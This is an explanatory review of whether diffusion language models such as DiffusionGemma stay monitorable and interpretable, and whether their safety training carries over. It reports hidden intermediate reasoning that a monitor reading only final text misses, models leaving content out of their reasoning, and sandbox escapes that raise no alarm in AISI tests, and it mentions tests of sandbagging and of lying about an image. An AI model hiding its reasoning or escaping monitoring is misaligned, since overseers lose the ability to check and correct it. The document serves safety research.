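DiffusionGemma passes two things from one denoising step to the next. One is the canvas of 256 tokens, which anyone can read. The other is a set of 256 self-conditioning vectors, one for each position:

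$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\,e_v.$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ at position $i$, and $e_v$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. The vector is the average of the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. At the next step, a small added network transforms this vector and adds it to the embedding of whatever token is on the canvas.

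Suppose the model is split evenly between "red" and "blue" at some position. The sampler puts a random token there, perhaps "ferry". A person reading the canvas sees only "ferry", but the vector carries half of "red" and half of "blue" into the next step. The model can therefore keep several options open without showing any of them on the canvas.

Engels and colleagues calculated the opaque depth both ways, with a context of 256,000 tokens:

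| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1× |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the vectors | 23,571 | 1.1× |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6× |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 denoising steps, and a typical run would have about a third of that depth. But the automatic calculator overstates Gemma 4's depth by counting a sorting operation used only for efficiency. Without such overheads, the ratio would be roughly the number of denoising steps, so the true maximum ratio is probably closer to 48 than to 28.6. Either way, nearly all of the difference between the two models depends on whether people can read the vectors.

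### Reducing the vectors to a few tokens

To find out, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors and checked whether the model still worked. At every position and step, they left the probabilities of the most likely tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so that it carried no information. They tried different cut-offs on tests of coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with thinking switched on. The model matched its original performance when they kept only the top 8 tokens, or only the tokens with a probability above 0.03, of which there can be at most 33.

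This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't depend on a hidden code spread across thousands of numbers. But the surviving tokens kept their exact probabilities, and a model could in principle store information in those probabilities. The scores are also averages, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether particular problems need the information they removed.

A short list of tokens is useful to a monitor only if the tokens mean something. The researchers therefore ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, for up to four canvases each. They sorted the surviving tokens into five groups:

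1. the token that ended up in that position
2. a token that ended up within ten positions of it
3. a token similar in meaning to the final one
4. a token similar to one of the final tokens nearby
5. anything else, which they counted as unreadable

With the 0.03 cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four groups, even in the earliest steps. The vectors mostly hold guesses about the text that is about to appear. The top-8 rule left many more tokens unexplained, especially in the later steps. By then the model often puts nearly all the probability on one token, and the other seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

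The first four groups are fairly broad. "Similar" means among the 50 nearest tokens by embedding, so up to 1,071 tokens could count as a match at any position. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a random token would rarely qualify, but a common word or punctuation mark would qualify much more easily, whatever its role in the computation. The 85% therefore shows that the tokens are related to the final text, but not that a reader would understand what they do.

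### Tests with a monitor

The researchers also measured monitorability directly, using tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In one type of test, they add something to the prompt, such as a hint towards one answer of a multiple-choice question, and check whether it changes the model's answers. A monitor then reads the model's full response and must detect the hint's influence. In another type, every solution to a problem needs one of a few known theorems, and the monitor must find evidence that the model used one.

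DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on monitorability, but DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter on every test. Guan and colleagues had found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so the result is slightly more favourable to diffusion than it looks from the scores.

But only six of the twelve datasets produced a usable comparison. Five were unusable because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the added text, and one because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The unusable datasets include the two most relevant to deception. One tests whether a model deliberately fails questions about dangerous knowledge when threatened with deletion, and the other tests whether it lies about having examined an image that the testers removed. The results therefore cover hints, flattery and theorems, and are little evidence of how well a monitor would catch a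 diffusion model that concealed something.

### Reasoning out of order

Engels and colleagues then watched individual answers form, step by step. They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, again with the answer first, as in Google DeepMind's arithmetic example. By the fourth step its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of both limits, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence. (The squares run from 21² to 28². Counting 400 itself would give 9.)

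Someone reading only the finished text would see an answer followed by a justification and might conclude that the model made up the justification afterwards. The intermediate denoising steps show that the reasoning came before the final answer, so in this case they are more informative than an autoregressive model's text would be. Sometimes, though, the model commits to an early answer before it finishes the reasoning and doesn't correct it, particularly when a correction would mean moving all the words after it.

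The same question produced two candidate texts at once. At the third step, the model gave about equal probability to a version with a one-digit answer and a version with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit shifts everything after it by one position, so the later positions held a mixture of both versions. One step later, the model had settled on a single digit. Engels and colleagues compare this to a beam search, in which a program follows several possible continuations and later picks one. So far they have seen it only for differences in spacing. They looked for cases where the model held two texts with quite different meanings and found no convincing evidence of any.

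Their most worrying example is a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, like the Fibonacci numbers. The prompt told the model to continue the sequence but replace any 3 in the units place with "Gold". With the ordinary Fibonacci numbers, the model would have to write 13 as "1Gold" and still use 13 to work out that 21 comes next.

DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the problem by putting the 3 on the canvas, using it to calculate the later terms, and replacing it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, couldn't do this task without a chain of thought, so the canvas served as DiffusionGemma's scratch paper. The calculation depended on the 3, but it doesn't appear in the answer, so a monitor that sees only the finished text would miss it.

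The digit was harmless, and anyone who saved the intermediate canvases could find it. Other behaviours are even easier to follow. When the model wrote a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, its first step marked nearly every position after 55 as empty, and the final answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, the model often settles the main logic before the variables and comments that come earlier in the file. These are individual examples, and Engels and colleagues don't know how common each behaviour is.

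### Where the reassurance could fail

The monitoring tests used answers that span many canvases, and each canvas becomes fixed text before the next begins. With thinking enabled, DiffusionGemma's average answer is about 4,000 tokens, which fills about 16 canvases, so a long argument has to be written out as readable text about 15 times before the last canvas begins. A model that satisfied outcome C could write the same answer in two stretches, with readable text fixed only once between them. Engels and colleagues list testing reasoning that fits within a single canvas as an open problem. Such tests would provide much better evidence about C.

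Training could also make the vectors harder to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that even an autoregressive model's reasoning may drift away from readable language as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because this training rewards results and depends less on human text. A diffusion model has more intermediate states that this training could change. Ordinary denoising training scores each step against real text, while reinforcement learning can score an answer that took many steps, so it rewards any intermediate state that leads to a better answer, readable or not. DiffusionGemma's reinforcement learning was mainly for speed, and a frontier developer would probably use far more. Engels and colleagues say that a large amount could make the vectors significantly more opaque.

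Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, they propose a stricter measure that depends on a model's design and training method rather than on whether researchers later learn to read its internal states. By this measure, LLaDA has low opaque depth because it passes only tokens between steps, while DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth because it passes vectors.

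The two teams disagree about mixtures of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count a weighted average of token embeddings as readable, as long as the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque, because a model trained only on text has never seen such an average and nothing in ordinary language corresponds to it. Neither argument fully fits DiffusionGemma. Its vectors are averages of familiar tokens, but its training did change, since it had to learn to use them. The experiment with the top 8 tokens supports counting this model's averages as readable. Sheffield and colleagues' stricter rule is more useful to a developer choosing a design, because the developer can apply it before training begins.

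Sheffield and colleagues' measure doesn't capture all their worries about diffusion. They suspect that even models like LLaDA will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, because the drafts look garbled and change everywhere at once. They consider an alternative rule that limits how much text a model may produce in one pass, where a sentence seems fine and 10,000 tokens seems concerning. DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas is closer to the sentence. They offer no measurements to support their suspicion about legibility, and DiffusionGemma's results so far count against it, though only at that canvas size.

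Even readable drafts cost money to monitor. A canvas that takes 12 steps, with 8 tokens kept at each of 256 positions, produces

$$12 \times 256 \times 8 = 24{,}576$$

tokens of record for 256 tokens of finished text, or 96 times as much. The 0.03 cut-off and the removal of duplicates would shrink this a great deal, but a monitor that read every step would still have several times more text to process. Developers adopt diffusion largely for speed and cost, so they would be tempted to check only the final text, which is where the "Gold" calculation disappears. If they did keep the drafts, Engels and colleagues think a diffusion model might turn out easier to monitor than a similar autoregressive one.

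### Autoregressive models are also getting harder to read

Matching Gemma 4, a small model from the first half of 2026, doesn't mean meeting the standard of readability that safety researchers had hoped to preserve. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in the frontier models AISI tests before release, some faster than AISI had expected.

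The clearest change is that models can now work out more without writing anything. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The earlier models that AISI tested could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by giving models explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they do it in ordinary use.

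Monitors that see only a model's actions have also become less effective. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. When Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape from the least protected sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. If reasoning becomes harder to read, developers can't simply rely on monitoring actions instead.

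This trend arose without diffusion, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects it to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and some changes to the network also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. The paper calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that together they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor as they scale. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of such control as good news.

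Astra's design may partly explain why it is harder to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe the model reasons less in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors asked developers in a 2025 paper to report such changes. Sheffield and colleagues cite reporting that Astra may be a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing each token. Pachocki has said that its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of OpenAI's models just before Astra, but they stress that it is unclear why Astra is harder to monitor. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor.

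The trend means a developer would give up less by switching to diffusion, because autoregressive models no longer write out as much of their reasoning. But it also makes a converted model riskier. A developer that converted a model like Astra would start with a network that can already solve hard problems in one pass, and would then run it a dozen or more times on each block. Engels and colleagues haven't tested how much DiffusionGemma can solve without a chain of thought. That test would be the most direct way to see whether the extra passes add hidden reasoning.

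Developers may be able to recover some of the lost readability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to fool one. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it. A developer applying the method to a diffusion model would have to decide whether to reward the intermediate drafts as well as the finished reasoning. Rewarding only the finished text would not train the model to keep a step like the erased 3.

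## Which interpretability tools transfer

If a model can use a step that never appears in its text, like the erased 3, researchers may have to study its activations instead, the vectors of numbers that a transformer holds for each position and updates at every layer. Most standard tools for reading activations have worked on at least one diffusion model after some changes, but the evidence comes mainly from masked models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. On DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues struggled to get one of the simplest tools to work on the middle layers. Diffusion drafting (outcome A) avoids this problem because the autoregressive network that checks the draft computes the same activations as before.

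| Tool | What it does | Where it has worked | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | detects one property in an activation | sentiment and topic in Dream and LLaDA | deception, and choosing when to read |
| Logit lens | shows which token a layer favours | late layers of Dream and LLaDA | DiffusionGemma's middle layers |
| Sparse autoencoder | splits an activation into features | Dream, LLaDA and two small models | reuse from the autoregressive parent |
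| Patching and circuit tracing | finds which parts cause an output | Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with all steps combined | causes that run from one step to the next |
| Steering vector | pushes activations towards a concept | Dream, LLaDA and two small models | steering without a large loss of fluency |
| Activation-to-text tools | describe an activation in words | autoregressive models only | any result on a diffusion model |

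### Two structural changes

Tools for autoregressive models, including the one for non-experts in *PatchLens* (2026), identify an activation by its layer and its position in the text. These are enough because a token's activations don't change once the model has written it.

Diffusion changes this in two ways. Within a canvas, attention runs in both directions, so a later word can influence an earlier one. The network also recomputes every position at each denoising step, so each position has a separate activation for every step. A 256-token canvas refined in 12 steps therefore produces 3,072 activations per layer, compared with 256 in an autoregressive model. Between canvases, influence still runs from earlier text to later text.

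Suppose an autoregressive model has generated "The ferry leaves port at noon" and a researcher wants to know why it produced "noon". One pass over the preceding words reproduces every activation that led to that word. The researcher can change these activations one at a time and see which changes make "noon" less likely.

With 12 denoising steps, the researcher first has to choose a step. "Noon" might become the most likely word at step 4, win acceptance at step 7, disappear at step 8 and return at step 9. Explaining step 7 means going back through steps 6, 5 and 4, and the influence can run in a loop: an early guess of "noon" makes "port" more likely, which then supports "noon". Information can pass between steps at any of the 256 positions, so a path from the last step back to the first could take

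$$256^{11} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

different sequences of positions. Methods based on gradients (which estimate how much a small change in each number would affect the output) can add up these effects without listing every path. But the sampler's random draws interrupt the gradient. In DiffusionGemma, only the vectors that carry predictions from one step to the next provide an unbroken route.

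Researchers could do less work by treating each intermediate canvas as readable text and tracing only the pass that follows it. This approach relies on the earlier finding that people can mostly read the information passed between steps.

### How DiffusionGemma orders its tokens

The old tools would need less adaptation if diffusion models settled their tokens roughly from left to right anyway. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepted each token in 600 answers. They measured the order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 when order is unrelated to position.

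| Task | τ | Pairs of tokens accepted together | Highest possible τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 28% | 0.85 |
| Completing code (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 49% | 0.71 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19% | 0.90 |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 50% | 0.71 |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 11% | 0.94 |
| JSON, a structured data format | −0.04 | 72% | 0.53 |

Tokens accepted at the same step have no order, which lowers τ. If a share $s$ of the pairs is tied, even perfect left-to-right order scores only $\sqrt{1-s}$, the limit shown in the last column. The measured values are well below these limits, so DiffusionGemma settles some tokens out of order. The order is closer to left-to-right over longer stretches. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the mathematics answers into stretches of 64 tokens and compared the order of the stretches, τ rose to 0.91.

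The sampler can also withdraw a token after accepting it. It did so 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 answers had no withdrawals. A researcher who studies the step at which the sampler first accepts a token may therefore be studying a choice that was later reversed.

Developers may restore left-to-right order because it can improve accuracy. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) compared samplers that settle tokens only at the left edge of the unfinished text with samplers that settle confident tokens anywhere. On GSM8K, the left-edge samplers scored 3 to 46 points higher, depending on the model. Settling several tokens per step instead of one changed accuracy by at most 2 points. A model that used a left-edge sampler would be easier to trace, although its attention would still run in both directions.

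### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one property, such as whether an answer is false, from activations. It computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot u),$$

where $u$ is the activation at a chosen layer and position, $w$ is a set of learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Autoregressive models offer obvious places to read. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes reading either before the answer begins or near its end. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested probes on three autoregressive models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Reading one middle layer, they scored between 0.904 and 1.000 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random false answer above a random true one. Guessing would score 0.5.

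Probes also find simple properties in diffusion models. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, blanked out half the tokens in film reviews and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. At each model's best layer, the probes were 98.2% accurate in Dream and 98.1% in LLaDA. They were 84.7% accurate in MDLM and 83.2% in SEDD, two models with 124 million parameters.

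But a monitor running during generation would have to decide where and when to read the activations. The researchers avoided both decisions by averaging the activations over all positions and fixing the share of blanks. Sentiment is also much easier to detect than deception.

Researchers have tried several ways to handle the timing problem when detecting false answers in diffusion models. *DynHD* (2026) follows how the model's uncertainty changes over the denoising steps, *HIVE* (2026) selects informative combinations of step and layer, and *DeMTS* (2026) treats the whole run as a set of time series. *TRE* (2026) warns that trained detectors of this kind may not generalise to new datasets.

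Asaria and colleagues' results are a reason to take that warning seriously. DiffusionGemma's confidence when it settled tokens predicted fairly well whether a mathematics answer was right (AUROC 0.749), but it did not predict whether a factual answer was right (AUROC 0.471). The factual test had only nine wrong answers, so it could have missed a weak signal.

### The logit lens

A language model converts its last layer's activations into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this assumes the earlier activations are already in the format the output layer uses. The lens also shows only what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

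Zhou and colleagues applied the lens at every layer and denoising step and checked how often its top token matched the final text. The match rate was low until layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA, then rose sharply. MDLM takes the noise level as an extra input. The lens matched at most 8% of MDLM's tokens without the noise level and up to 87% with it.

The lens can also reveal which token a model will later write in a blank position. At such positions, MDLM's last layer favoured the eventual token 3.6% of the time at the first step and 53.1% at the last.

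Engels and colleagues got the lens to work on the predictions DiffusionGemma passes between steps, but not on the layers in between. They don't know why, and suggest trying a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. DiffusionGemma may form its predictions late, as Dream and LLaDA do. If so, the lens would show little in the middle layers. Autoregressive models also settle some predictions only in their last few layers. Dream may have inherited its late jump from Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model it was converted from, but Zhou and colleagues didn't run the lens on Qwen2.5.

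### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features:

$$x \approx \sum_j h_j v_j.$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction that ideally stands for one recognisable concept, and nearly all the strengths $h_j$ are zero. An SAE for an autoregressive model learns from activations computed on complete preceding text. In a diffusion model, a word's activation also depends on the noise level, meaning how much of the text is blank, so the training examples have to cover the whole range of noise levels.

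*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on six layers each of Dream and LLaDA, with separate SAEs for blank and visible positions. Another language model could describe many of the features in words and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. An SAE trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer tested, so developers may not need to retrain every SAE after each round of tuning.

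Replacing an activation with an SAE's approximation normally makes a model's predictions slightly worse, but in Dream's early layers it sometimes made them better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage. It also means that the SAE changed the computation it was supposed to describe, so a lower loss isn't evidence that the description is more faithful.

Features in diffusion models also change during denoising. In Dream's deep layers, they kept shifting after the sampler had fixed a token, at least when it filled the positions with the most confident predictions first. Zhou and colleagues found that in MDLM, topic features had half formed after 2% of the denoising steps, while sentiment features took 23% to reach the same point. In Dream, all the features they tracked formed in the last quarter of the steps. A monitor that checked for a feature at only one fixed step could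 easily miss it.

### Activation patching and circuit tracing

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Circuit tracing uses many such tests, or estimates of them, to find the connections in the network that matter most for a task. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used it to compare two autoregressive models with their diffusion conversions. For each model and task they kept the 1,000 connections with the strongest estimated effect. Their overlap scores imply roughly these numbers of shared connections:

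| Task | Shared, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Average layer, before → after | Shared, LLaMA 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out which person received something | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Naming a later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |

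The first two tasks depend only on the text before the answer, and the last two depend on the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion tends to preserve the old computation where it still suits the task and reorganise it elsewhere. In both pairs, the computation moved to much earlier layers only for the last two tasks, which supports this conclusion. The overlap in connections fits it less well, because Dream shares more connections with Qwen2.5 on the missing-phrase task than on the task about people.

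Some of the shared connections matter. Removing those for the task about people cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%. A circuit already mapped in an autoregressive model is therefore a sensible starting point for studying the converted model, but researchers would have to check each task again.

Circuits in the converted models may also be harder to explain. In Qwen2.5, single components often strongly favoured one answer, whereas in Dream the evidence was spread over many components that each weakly favoured an answer. A researcher would therefore be less likely to trace a behaviour to a single part of the network.

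Kong and colleagues combined the effects from all denoising steps, so their circuits show where the computation happens but not at which step. Explaining how DiffusionGemma used the 3 before erasing it requires patching from one denoising step to another, which Engels and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Steering vectors

Adding a steering vector to a model's activations pushes the model towards a concept. Researchers usually calculate the vector as the difference between average activations on two sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests. In an autoregressive model, only the last token of a prompt can attend to the whole prompt, so researchers often take the activations from that token. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also tries earlier tokens, since in a masked model these can attend to the whole prompt too. It takes the vector from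 one pass over the prompt and then applies it at every denoising step. DiffusionGemma processes its prompt with causal attention, so the last token should still be suitable there.

Applying the same push at every step can damage the text. Zhou and colleagues steered with SAE features and compared a constant push with one concentrated on the steps where the feature was forming. On MDLM, both produced the desired attribute about equally well, with average classifier scores of 89.5% and 89.1%. But perplexity (lower is better) was 86.3 with the constant push and 59.7 with the concentrated one, compared with 46.0 without steering.

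Ordinary steering vectors worked much better on Dream than on LLaDA. On Dream they raised the average score from 30.8% to 95.5%, with better fluency than SAE steering. On LLaDA they raised it only from 35.1% to 52.8%. Dream was converted from an autoregressive model and LLaDA was trained from scratch, so steering vectors may suit converted models better, but two models are too few to establish that.

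Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that SAE steering often works better on diffusion models than on autoregressive ones. On their combined measure of concept strength and fluency, the best version of Dream, a diffusion model, scored 0.38 at the deepest layer tested, while the autoregressive Qwen2.5 scored −0.02. Qwen2.5 was slightly ahead at layer 14. They tried the same range of steering strengths on both models, but steered Dream at each of 30 denoising steps. Dream therefore received more steering in total, which could explain some of its advantage.

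### Describing activations in words

Two newer tools produce sentences instead of scores. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description is good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about activations inserted into its prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines the autoencoder's input as the activation at one layer and one token position, and does not specify a denoising step.

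Engels and colleagues hope these tools will help if simpler ones fail, but have so far only proposed trying them on DiffusionGemma. Describing every position in a canvas at each of 12 steps would take 3,072 descriptions per layer, so they ask whether one description could cover the whole canvas. An oracle for DiffusionGemma might be fairly easy to build, because it would be a copy of the model that could run in autoregressive mode while answering questions about activations from diffusion mode.

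Such answers would still need checking. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether an oracle can report it, so an oracle's failure to mention deception would not show that the model was honest.

### How much being a transformer guarantees

Engels and colleagues suspect that many standard tools will work on DiffusionGemma because most of its network is an ordinary transformer. This is reasonable for the software, since researchers can record or change activations in the same places, but a shared architecture is a weaker guide to what the activations mean. Zhou and colleagues compared SAE features from MDLM and SEDD, which have the same architecture and training data but different training losses, and found almost no similarity (0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical directions). MDLM's features were closer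 to those of Dream (0.23), even though Dream is 56 times larger and has a different architecture.

DiffusionGemma also differs from the models on which the tools have worked. It starts from random tokens instead of blanks, passes vectors between steps, and sends each token through a few of its many experts. Any of these differences could affect an SAE or a probe trained in the usual way.

DiffusionGemma can generate text autoregressively or by diffusion with the same weights, so researchers could use it to separate two reasons a probe might transfer poorly. They could train a probe on Gemma 4, run it on DiffusionGemma in autoregressive mode, and then run it in diffusion mode on the same finished text. A drop in accuracy between Gemma 4 and autoregressive mode would come from the conversion training, and a further drop in diffusion mode would come from the way the model processes the canvas.

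## Whether safety training and filters carry over

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests before release, and many also filter their output. A diffusion model can learn refusals from examples much as an autoregressive one does, and ordinary filters can process its finished text. Preference training and reinforcement learning need more adaptation, because they use the probability of a whole answer, which a diffusion model can usually only estimate. Watermarks, which identify text as machine-written, need a new design. Diffusion drafting (outcome A) requires none of these changes, because the autoregressive model still determines the final text.

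### Learning refusals from examples

Supervised safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. A diffusion model learns these refusals as it learns other text, by restoring parts that the trainer has hidden or corrupted. This can be enough to make a model refuse plainly harmful requests. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two diffusion models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. LLaDA, whose instruction tuning used only supervised examples, gave unsafe answers to 86.3% of the requests before tuning and 1.3% afterwards. Dream's rate fell from 66.5% to 1.9%.

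### Where preference training needs a probability

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same request, such as a refusal $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. A common version, direct preference optimization, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

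Here $x$ is the request, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two models, and $\sigma$ converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. An autoregressive model computes each $\log \pi$ exactly in one pass. For a diffusion model, trainers usually substitute an estimate of the likelihood bound, made by hiding random tokens and scoring the network's predictions for them.

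The estimate is noisy because it depends on which tokens happen to be hidden. Suppose only one token in an answer is hard to predict, with a surprise of 5 nats, and each token has a 10% chance of being hidden. Nine times out of ten, that token stays visible and the estimate is 0. Otherwise, the estimate is 5/0.1 = 50. The average is 5, which is correct, but the standard deviation is 15, three times the true value.

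LLaDA 1.5 reduces this noise in two main ways. It takes more samples, each with a different share of hidden tokens, and it hides the same tokens when scoring the trained model and the frozen copy. In the example, suppose the frozen copy's surprisal at the hard token is 4.5 nats, so the true difference between the models is 0.5. Hiding the same tokens for both models, instead of choosing them separately at random, cuts the standard deviation of the estimated difference from about 20 to 1.5, because most of the noise cancels.

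### Noise and bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers and a scorer rewards each one. A typical policy-gradient method then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\,A(y)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the answer, and $A(y)$ measures how much better than expected the answer was. Most methods also limit how far the ratio can move from 1. For a diffusion model the ratio becomes $\exp(B_\theta - B_{\text{old}})$, where each $B$ is an estimated bound on the answer's log-probability.

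The exponential magnifies errors. An error of 10 nats over a 500-token answer multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Even if the errors average zero before the exponential, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 nats make the average ratio 7.4 times too large. A few badly estimated answers can then dominate an update.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) divides the difference by the answer's length before taking the exponential. The same 10-nat error then changes the ratio by only 2%. Of the four variants compared, only the one that used the bound for whole answers learned quickly and stably. Dividing by length also shrinks real differences, so the method no longer optimises quite the same quantity.

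The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes d1, the first policy-gradient method for these models, which takes less compute. d1 blanks the whole answer, hides random parts of the prompt and reads every token's probability from a single pass. Each token's score therefore doesn't depend on the other tokens in the answer, so "Potter" scores no higher for following "Harry". Later methods mostly try to estimate the bound better. BGPO makes larger numbers of samples practical, and GDPO replaces some random sampling with fixed choices. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead changes how the model generates its trial answers, so that the estimates vary less.

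More samples reduce noise but not bias, which comes from the gap between the bound and the true probability. *GDSD* (2026) reports that training can work with as few as four samples per answer, but that the bias can make training collapse. *DiPOD* (2026) explains that in theory the gap closes when a model is perfectly trained, but no real model is. Turok and colleagues' exact scoring would avoid the gap for some samplers, but it would require a lot of computation for answers thousands of tokens long.

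Block diffusion makes the problem easier because the bound is tighter for small blocks. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) says that noise and compute requirements had confined earlier reinforcement learning to small experiments. Its developers made training on long answers practical by computing the bounds for all of an answer's blocks in parallel. A developer aiming for outcome B could therefore probably do reinforcement learning at scale, while one aiming for outcome C would face more bias.

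### DiffusionGemma's two training stages

Google DeepMind started from the released version of Gemma 4, which had already been through safety training. In the first stage of conversion, the network learned from examples to restore corrupted canvases. After that stage, it wrote well when allowed many passes, but with the usual limit of 48 it often got stuck repeating a token. Repeated tokens are easy to predict, so entropy fell and the sampler stopped early, as if the canvas were finished.

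The second stage combined reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce in a few passes what it could already write in many. DiffusionGemma was its own teacher. It generated answers using many passes, and training increased their reward and taught the model to reach similar answers in fewer passes. As its predictions became more certain, the stopping rule ended denoising sooner, so the training examples also took fewer passes to generate. The stage added 10 points to the average score on a science test and a coding test, and raised tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20.

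It also made answers nearly half as long. Reinforcement learning often does the opposite to autoregressive models, which learn to reason for longer to earn more reward. Shorter reasoning saves time but leaves less for a monitor to read.

The effect of conversion on refusals is unknown. The training data came from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning recipe, and Google DeepMind names helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction following as the targets. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless, so a developer would need to measure them again after conversion.

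### Whether refusals survive conversion

Google's model card for *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it* reports "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals in tests without safety filters. It gives no rates and compares the model with the older Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's results in almost the same words, also without rates. DiffusionGemma may refuse as reliably as Gemma 4, but these documents don't give enough information to tell.

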